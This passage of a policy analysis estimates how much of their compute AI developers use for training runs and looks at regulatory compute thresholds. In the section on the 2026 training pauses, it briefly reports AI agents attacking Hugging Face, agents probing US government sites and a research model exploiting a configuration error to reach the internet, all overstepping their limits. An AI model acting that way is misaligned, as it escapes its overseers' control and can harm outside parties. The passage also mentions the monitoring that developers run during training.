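in 100 days. The run was 3% of this. Since the division could have had anywhere from 124,000 to 480,000 H100e, the range is 1.5% to 6%. Measured against all the chips Meta owned, the fraction falls to 0.9%. All of these are somewhat too low, because Meta's fleet was growing fast and the run had ended months earlier.

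GPT-4.5 is harder, because OpenAI has published neither its parameter count nor its training data. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The estimate of the cluster relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric middle of the two ranges is 63,000 chips and 122 days. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, the run comes to

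63,000 × 0.989e15 × 0.30 × 1.05e7 ≈ 2.0e26 FLOP.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, also takes GPT-4.5 to have used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or 2.1e26. But Epoch AI's list has only 6.4e25, calculated from benchmark scores. The hardware estimate is more believable, because even the smallest cluster and the shortest duration would give 9e25 at the same utilisation. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit numbers and got 30% of that higher peak, the run was twice as large, about 4e26.

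If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later, it averaged about 212,000 between May and September 2024. On that estimate, the 63,000 chips were 30% of the fleet, and a run of 2.0e26 FLOP was 18% of its 100-day capacity.

OpenAI couldn't fit the GPT-4.5 training run into one cluster. "We had to go to multicluster training," its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. An estimate based on one site in Arizona could therefore miss some of the chips.

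### Why xAI came closest

If xAI used 100,000 H100s for all 90 days of the run, Grok 3's 3.5e26 FLOP would require 23% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput. Epoch AI's 2025 list puts the run at 4.6e26 FLOP, which would require 30% and raise the used fraction from 34% to 44%. A well-run cluster could reach either 23% or 30% of peak.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million at rental prices. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e by February 2025 and could have supplied those hours in 51 days. The table adds the 34,000 H100e that xAI probably had elsewhere. If the 30,000 Blackwells that xAI added to Colossus 1 during 2025 were already available, the run's fraction of the limit falls from 42% to about 31%.

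Epoch AI scaled its Grok 4 estimate up from what it knew about Grok 3, using public statements by xAI that Epoch calls "often vague". Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Chips do far less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning, which makes the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP less reliable. If half of the 246 million chip-hours ran at 5% utilisation and the rest at 30%, the run used 3.1e26 FLOP, about 26% of capacity.

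xAI had good reasons to use so much of its fleet. It had built Colossus 1 as a single large campus, and Epoch AI thinks it probably spent less on inference than on research and training in 2024. Meta also had a large cluster at the end of that year, with 100,000 H100s that it said it would use to train its leading models. But the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth, which Meta never released, is 5.2e25 FLOP. That is a tenth of what the 100,000-chip cluster could do in 100 days.

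### The DeepSeek dispute

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. Many commentators compared this with the hundreds of millions of dollars American developers were spending, and some concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding chips.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its total combined roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, all Hopper chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. Neither claim came with documents that outsiders could check.

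SemiAnalysis's mix of 50,000 chips adds up to 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's figure for the same number of chips, because it includes H20s, which are slow at arithmetic.

The size of the V3 run isn't in much doubt. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3e24 FLOP. Spread over 2.788 million H800-hours, this is 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 33% of the 16-bit peak. The disclosed chips could therefore have done the work at ordinary efficiency in 57 days, without any hidden ones. What V3 says about DeepSeek's spare capacity depends entirely on the assumed stock:

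| Assumed stock | H100e | 100-day capacity, FLOP | Share used by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disclosed cluster only | 2,048 | 1.1e25 | 31% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate | 24,500 | 1.3e26 | 2.6% |
| Wang's claim | 50,000 | 2.6e26 | 1.3% |

DeepSeek gave the cluster and cost of one final run, while Wang and SemiAnalysis were describing all the chips the company could use. DeepSeek's report explicitly leaves earlier research and experiments out of the cost. Twenty thousand H100s and H800s supply 175 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 1.6% of them.

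If the final run was between a tenth and a quarter of the total cost, as at the companies discussed below, developing V3, including the earlier experiments, cost about $25 million to $58 million. At $2 an hour, that is 12 to 29 million chip-hours, which 20,000 chips could supply in one to two months. This is compatible with DeepSeek having 20,000 or 50,000 chips, but it doesn't prove that it had either.

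In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's "B-series". Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a Huawei chip.

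Cunningham concludes that the Huawei fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. He finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 model on these chips, and thinks the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. So the 16,000 chips, like the 2,048 before them, are probably only part of the company's stock.

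### How much of R&D goes to final runs

V3's missing costs are typical. R&D compute is all the computing a company spends on developing models, including experiments, synthetic data and runs that never lead to a release. Epoch AI has compared it with final runs at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
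| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's total comes from documents that it showed investors in September 2024 and that reporters saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, which is one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. With four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs' share of it would fall to about 7%. The documents include projections for the last quarter of 2024.

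Epoch AI's estimate for final runs covers the models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025, to allow for the time between training and release. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the cost. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5's final run used 63,000 H100s for 122 days and cost $390 million at about $2.10 per GPU-hour, out of roughly $480 million for all final runs. Epoch AI counted OpenAI's smaller runs to prepare for GPT-4.5 as experiments.

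MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this with the models that the companies released one quarter later, and converted each model's size into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 1e24 FLOP on H800s at 25% of their 16-bit peak takes 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu vary the price from $1.50 to $3 and the utilisation over the ranges described in the previous section. Halving the utilisation would double the estimated cost, and so double the share of final runs.

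MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because they couldn't remove the R&D spending on Hailuo from the total.

The total for MiniMax is doubtful. A separate Epoch AI comparison gives $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, about the same as Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the true share is below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, since its R&D figure covers only payments to outside computing providers, not the hardware the company owns.

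Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from three companies. Cunningham, writing about Chinese developers in general, thinks the final run may take a fifth of the computing or less.

### Spending and FLOP

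These percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would be different. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix bugs and restart failed runs. If OpenAI's experiments got half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of the spending would be about 17% of the FLOP. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's 22.6% of the spending would be 37% of the FLOP.

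The share of spending is the better guide for comparison with a capacity bound. If a company pays about the same for every chip-hour, its spending shows how it divided its chips' time. A capacity bound assumes that all this time, including the hours that experiments waste, could go to one efficient run.

### The half that serves users

Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI reports that R&D and inference each had roughly half.

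| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

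The Anthropic figures come from press reports of projections made late in the year. Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so a different margin would change the split. The OpenAI figures again leave out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, these chips alone could do 4.6e27 FLOP, nine times as much as Grok 4's run. If OpenAI still spent a tenth of its R&D budget on final runs, those runs used about 5% of its computing in 2025. Nobody has published the actual share for that year.

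### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5, its main new model that year, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest explanation.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reinforcement-learning methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training give the same performance that would otherwise have needed $200 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies between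 benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to make. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for users, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

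OpenAI had enough chips to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models with GPT-5, which Transformer calculates would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI's 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 could have done that in about 50 days at 30% of their 8-bit peak, or about 100 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak. But OpenAI would have had to stop most of its experiments and much of its service to customers during that time.

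If training GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5's 2.0e26 FLOP, it used at most a tenth of the computation the end-2024 fleet could do in 100 days. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the extra capacity went into experiments to decide what to train.

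The size of GPT-5's run also depends on what counts as part of it. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, one could argue that the larger model's training counts too.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training computation from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the computation for reinforcement learning about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon match the computation for pre-training, and further growth would require larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but hasn't published the size of the run.

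### Runs in 2026

The 2026 runs with usable figures are Chinese. Meituan, a local-commerce company, trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so Cunningham estimates the training compute as 6 × 48e9 × 35e12 = 1.0e25 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 3.4e26 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 33.

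Meituan didn't name the chips, but said they had less memory than an H800. Cunningham concludes they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs are equivalent to about 16,800 H100s. He estimates the run took about a month, so it used roughly 12% of what the cluster could do in 100 days, or 23% if the chips can train only in 16-bit numbers. Any other chips Meituan has would lower these percentages. The estimate assumes 30% utilisation, since Meituan hasn't disclosed the run's duration or efficiency.

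Cunningham also estimates that training Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took 2.4e25 FLOP. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained on, so he assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. Without an estimate of Moonshot's chip count, we can't tell what fraction of the company's largest possible run this was.

Neither the developers nor Epoch AI has published run sizes for the leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 models. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, and in July it still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known run. It projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but this extrapolates an earlier trend and doesn't count actual runs.

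The money available for larger runs has kept growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If Anthropic still spent 60% of that on R&D, and a tenth of its R&D spending on final runs, those runs would have cost about $600 million in three months. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. However, both ratios come from earlier years, and one comes from another company.

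## What does a loose bound still tell us?

A capacity bound is the largest training run that a developer's hardware allows. It rules out any larger run, but it doesn't show whether a smaller one took place.

### Ruling a run out

Some lawmakers have used 1e26 FLOP as a threshold. A developer with about 1,300 H100e could do 5e25 FLOP in a year at 60% utilisation, so it can't have done a run above the threshold unless the analyst missed some of its chips.

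The second developer has 1.56 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's median for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, these chips could do 8e27 FLOP, and the strict bound is 5.8e28 FLOP. The lower figure is already 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, so the calculation rules out almost nothing for this developer.

Most developers that a regulator worries about are like the second one. The strict bound passes 1e26 at about 2,700 H100e, which need only 4 MW of IT power. To rule out such a run, an analyst has to be sure that a fairly small company doesn't have a few thousand more chips than it seems to. Site databases that start at around 100 MW are little help with this.

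A central estimate can't replace the strict bound here, because a long and efficient run can be several times larger.

Finding that a company has enough chips for a training run is weak evidence that it did the run. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has secretly trained a model above 1e26 FLOP, and then learns that it has 30,000 H100s. Out of 100 companies with that 10% chance, 10 would have done the run, and all 10 would have the chips. Perhaps half of the other 90 would have them too, so the chance rises from 10% to 10 in 55, or 18%. If the analyst had instead learned that the company had only 1,000 H100s, the chance would have fallen to almost zero.

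A bound can also expose a mistake in the inventory. DeepSeek's disclosed cluster of 2,048 H800s has a strict bound of about 7.7e25 FLOP. Proof that DeepSeek had done a run of 1e26 FLOP would show that the company had used other chips.

### From a bound to a likely run

An analyst can still estimate the likely size of the second developer's run by making an assumption about the fraction of capacity used. If the median fraction is 5% and 90% of cases lie between 1% and 30%, a capacity of 8e27 FLOP implies a median run of 4e26 FLOP and a 90% range of 8e25 to 2.4e27 FLOP.

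This is a Bayesian calculation, in which the analyst starts with an assumption based on past cases and revises it as evidence about the developer comes in. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which the seven documented runs don't support very well. Their used fractions have a median of 12%, and two of them, both xAI's, are above 30%. If the assumption were right, only about one run in twenty would be that high.

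Fitting a lognormal distribution to the seven cases gives a median of 10% and a 90% range of about 1.6% to 65%. The table compares the two assumptions for the developer with a capacity of 8e27 FLOP.

| Size of its largest run | Used fraction required | Chance, assumed range | Chance, fitted to seven cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e26 FLOP | 1.25% | 91% | 97% |
| Above 5e26 FLOP | 6.25% | 41% | 67% |
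| Above 1e27 FLOP | 12.5% | 19% | 43% |
| Above 5e27 FLOP | 62.5% | under 1% | 5% |

Under both assumptions, a run above 1e26 FLOP is very likely, but the probabilities they give for a run above 1e27 differ by more than a factor of two. Seven cases are too few to settle which assumption is better. They also aren't a random sample, because analysts mostly estimate the size of famous flagship runs and can't calculate a used fraction for runs they don't know about.

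Spending figures suggest that a used fraction near 5% would be reasonable for a developer that splits its flagship training among about four equal runs. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million, or 5.7% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024. A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so 5.7% of a year's computing is 21% of what the fleet could do in 100 days, compared with the 18% estimated from chip counts. By the same conversion, a developer that puts 5% of its yearly computing into one flagship model has a used fraction of about 18%. Dividing that computing among four equal runs gives each a fraction just under 5%.

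OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, provides a rough test. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas. If these were Blackwells, like most of the site's chips, they would equal about 253,000 H100e, which could do 1.3e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. That is 15% of what OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done. The true fraction is probably lower, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Either assumption is compatible with Astra.

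The used fraction may also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed, so the hardware for a much larger run already exists. Even if the fraction was 5% last year, it could be 30% this year.

### Should chips that serve users count?

A developer's fleet includes chips used to answer users' questions, and whether to count them toward the bound depends on how easily the developer could move them to training. Anthropic's IPO filing is the best evidence so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides these chips between training and serving users.

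Some chips are easier to move to a large training run than others. Chips on a large campus already have fast links, so the developer mainly has to stop one program and start another. Chips scattered over many smaller sites would need methods for training over slow links, or they could generate data for a run elsewhere, which is close to what they already do. Nvidia's H20s add little to pre-training wherever they are, because they are slow at arithmetic.

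There is little public evidence about how quickly such a switch could happen. Reassigning chips on one campus could plausibly take days, but making a run work well on chips from several makers would take much longer because each kind needs its own software.

The bigger obstacle is the revenue lost by serving fewer customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. Those customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue. If Anthropic had moved all the computing that served them to training for 100 days, it would have lost about $9 billion of revenue to gain computing that cost it at most $1.3 billion. At the second quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the loss would have been closer to $13 billion. Renting more chips would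 be far cheaper, if any were available.

Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the half-year, or 7% of its computing. If that share applies to the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, free users occupied about 85,000. If Anthropic used these for training instead, they could do 4.4e26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly the size of Grok 4's run, and Anthropic would lose almost no revenue directly.

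A strict bound should include inference chips, because a government or a desperate company might accept the loss from diverting them to training. A central estimate should leave most of them out. This choice matters less than the assumed utilisation, for which plausible values differ by a factor of 4. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use, so adding the rest raises its capacity by at most a factor of 1.5. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and other uses in 2025, so its factor is about 2.

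### Where inference ends and training begins

Training and inference are becoming hard to separate. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training, but most of its chip time goes to inference, and synthetic data also comes from inference.

Company accounts don't follow the technical line between training and inference either. Anthropic's R&D spending includes its own staff's use of Claude, which may have nothing to do with training a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped some "frontier model inference in research clusters" after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This inference served research rather than customers.

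According to the same post, besides training and serving its models, OpenAI now uses chips to run automated monitors over their activity during reinforcement learning and tests with tools. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If a run consisted entirely of monitored inference, monitoring would leave about a sixth less computing for the run itself.

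Inference that helps train one company's model can run on another company's chips. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The chips that generated those answers were serving Anthropic's customers, so that computing would count toward Anthropic's capacity, not MiniMax's.

For a strict bound, the analyst can count every chip, whatever it is used for. A central estimate is harder because it depends on how the chips are divided among uses, and an outsider who knew exactly how many were running inference still wouldn't know how many were being used to develop a new model.

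### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice held back training in the summer and autumn of 2026, and these cases help show what a capacity estimate can detect. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

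The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal inference of the company's most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's statements would have thought the pause was still going on.

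None of this changed OpenAI's capacity, since it had the same chips, buildings and cooling units. If a pause had idled all 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra, IT power use would have fallen by about 209 MW, a quarter of the Texas site's capacity. A count of cooling units wouldn't show that drop, but an electricity meter might, unless OpenAI moved other work onto the chips.

Allowing for the pauses wouldn't have changed a capacity estimate much. Both pauses fit into a period of 100 days, so if each had stopped all training, a run over that period would have lost 25 days and a quarter of its FLOP. That loss is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, so analysts can't treat these pauses as one-off events.

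Anthropic then delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted better security and alignment first. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay. The post still concludes that something was moved, because the company had mentioned the delay in its IPO filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This evidence rests on the company's interest in avoiding that risk, and hardware counts add nothing to it.

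A delay may even make the run larger. If Anthropic's fleet grows only as fast as worldwide chip sales, doubling every nine months, it will have about 11% more chips after six weeks. Anthropic can use them all if the run hasn't started.

Developers' new security rules could reduce the number of chips available for one run. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for work on Astra. A central estimate should leave out chips that don't meet a developer's own rules, but a strict bound should include them because the developer can drop those rules.

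### Is capacity a good proxy for capability?

Regulators and rivals usually care more about what a model can do than about how many FLOP were used to train it. The argument for using computing capacity as a proxy for capability is that it limits almost everything a developer does, including the experiments it uses to decide what to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and notes that companies with a lot of it, mainly OpenAI and Google, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

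On this view, capacity can be a better guide than the size of the final run. An analyst who watched only run sizes would have thought OpenAI was slowing down between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though its research budget and total fleet were growing.

Sceptics reply that better methods make a fixed amount of computing more effective every year, by a factor of about three on Epoch AI's estimate. A strict bound below 1e26 FLOP requires fewer than 2,700 H100e today. To rule out a model as capable as a 1e26 run produces now, the limit would have to fall to about 900 H100e in a year and 300 in two. The bound is still useful for comparing developers, because all of them benefit from better methods and one with a tenth of the computing stays behind. Epoch AI adds that some methods help large runs more than small ones. But staying behind doesn't reassure a regulator who worries about a particular dangerous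 ability, because the small developer will reach it sooner or later.

Developers can also copy each other. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4e24 FLOP, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4e25. But a copier still needs months to work out what its rival did and then do its own run, and the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their R&D computing for experiments, which suggests that copying hasn't removed their need to run them.

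Distillation, which in this debate means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most serious of these objections. Epoch AI gives several examples:

- An open model called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its method.
- A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 62% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%.
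- A model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored only 34%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks they were trained for and worse on other tasks. A company can also limit access to its model's strongest abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities.

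Distillation weakens a bound more than the other two objections do, because it lets a developer benefit from computation done outside its own fleet. If distillation cut the compute needed fivefold, the developer with a bound of 5e25 FLOP could match a 2.5e26 FLOP run done without it. Someone else must train the stronger model first, so the leading developers' capacity still limits how soon anyone can reach that level.

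The last objection is that small runs can matter. A model for one narrow task may need little computing, and small models keep catching up with larger ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that anyone can probably use a new frontier ability freely within a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. A capacity bound cannot rule out work on that scale, but it can identify the few developers likely to reach a new ability first, which gives a regulator some months to prepare.

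Capacity is a worse proxy for countries than for companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Two countries with equal capacity may therefore have very different leading models.

### Which facts would tighten the estimate most

Better chip counts would hardly narrow the range for the size of a run. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet spans a factor of 1.75, and the assumed range for the used fraction spans a factor of 30. Together they give a 31-fold range, which knowing the exact number of chips would reduce only to 30-fold.

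The number of chips used in the run is the most useful single fact, as the figures for Astra show. Once that number is known, the remaining uncertainty comes from utilisation and duration.

| What the analyst knows about the run | Range for its size, high ÷ low |
|---|---|
| The developer's total number of chips | 31 |
| Also the number of chips in the run | 6 |
| Also the start and end dates | 4 |
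| Also the number format | 2 |

These ranges assume 15% to 60% utilisation and runs of 60 to 180 days. Knowing how many parameters the model uses per token and how many tokens it was trained on would be better still, because they give the FLOP of pre-training regardless of hardware. Most of these facts can come only from the developer, which won't supply them if it wants to hide a run.

An outsider can tighten the strict bound without help by checking when the chips arrived. OpenAI's fleet averaged about half its year-end size over 2025, so at 60% utilisation the strict bound for runs completed by the end of that year falls from 6.5e28 to 3.4e28 FLOP.

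## How do laws and treaty proposals use capacity limits?

Developers have most of the information that would narrow an outsider's estimate, and a government can order them to disclose it. It can also limit the hardware, for instance by capping how many chips a country may import. Treaty proposals have to go further, because two rival states that agree to limit training runs must convince each other that neither has undisclosed chips.

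### Reporting large clusters

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, the network between them carried over 100 Gbit/s, and it could in theory do 1e20 operations per second.

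At its full speed of 1e20 operations per second, a cluster of that size needs 11.6 days to do 1e26 operations. At 30% utilisation it needs 39 days, and in 100 days at that rate it can do 2.6e26. The order also required developers to report any training run above 1e26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was 1e23, which the same cluster would pass in under an hour at 30% utilisation.

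The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a number format. Its reporting threshold of 1e20 operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or about 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. An owner with 70,000 H100s had to report them under the 8-bit reading but not the 16-bit one.

Either way, many clusters that could do a reportable run fell below the reporting threshold for clusters. About 19,500 H100e, two-fifths of the lower threshold, can reach 1e26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The developer still had to report the run, but the government would have had no separate report of the hardware to compare it with. The single-site condition has also weakened as developers have learned to train across several data centres.

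The government could still have learned from the reports about sites that outsiders miss. A cluster at the lower threshold needs about 73 MW of IT power with H100s, or 42 MW with GB200s. Epoch AI's database generally leaves out American sites below about 100 MW. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

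### Capping the chips in a country

A week before that, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025) and sorted countries into tiers.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8) or its 16-bit speed (989 × 16), so TPP avoids the ambiguity in the executive order. The licence requirement covered all data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones.

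Eighteen close allies of the United States had no cap on chip imports, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, had no allowance. Most other countries could each import chips with a total TPP of 790 million (about 50,000 H100s) between 2025 and 2027. Approved data-centre operators could import more under separate limits.

Such a cap limits the size of training runs because nobody in a country with only 50,000 H100e can train a model with more FLOP than those chips can do. In 100 days at 30% utilisation they can do 2.6e26 FLOP, and the strict bound for a year at 60% is 1.9e27. The cap was therefore far too high to keep a country below 1e26. It could have kept a country well behind the leading developers, since Epoch AI expected the largest run of late 2027 to use about 2.5 million H100e, fifty times the cap.

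But the cap was based on where chips were located, so a company in a capped country could still have rented chips in the United States. Smuggled chips wouldn't have counted toward the cap either. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so the cap was never tested.

### Limits on the run itself

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the compute used in a training run, not for hardware capacity. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, once training has used more than 1e25 FLOP. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 1e26 FLOP.

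A developer can count its own operations accurately, so it knows whether it has crossed a threshold of this kind. A regulator has to rely on the developer's report or check it against the hardware, and developers seldom have so little hardware that the check can rule out a crossing. By the strict bound, a developer needs only about 270 H100e to pass the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP within a year. With H100s, that takes less than half a megawatt of IT power. A capacity bound can therefore show that a university laboratory is below the threshold, but it is not useful for checking any company whose business is training language models.

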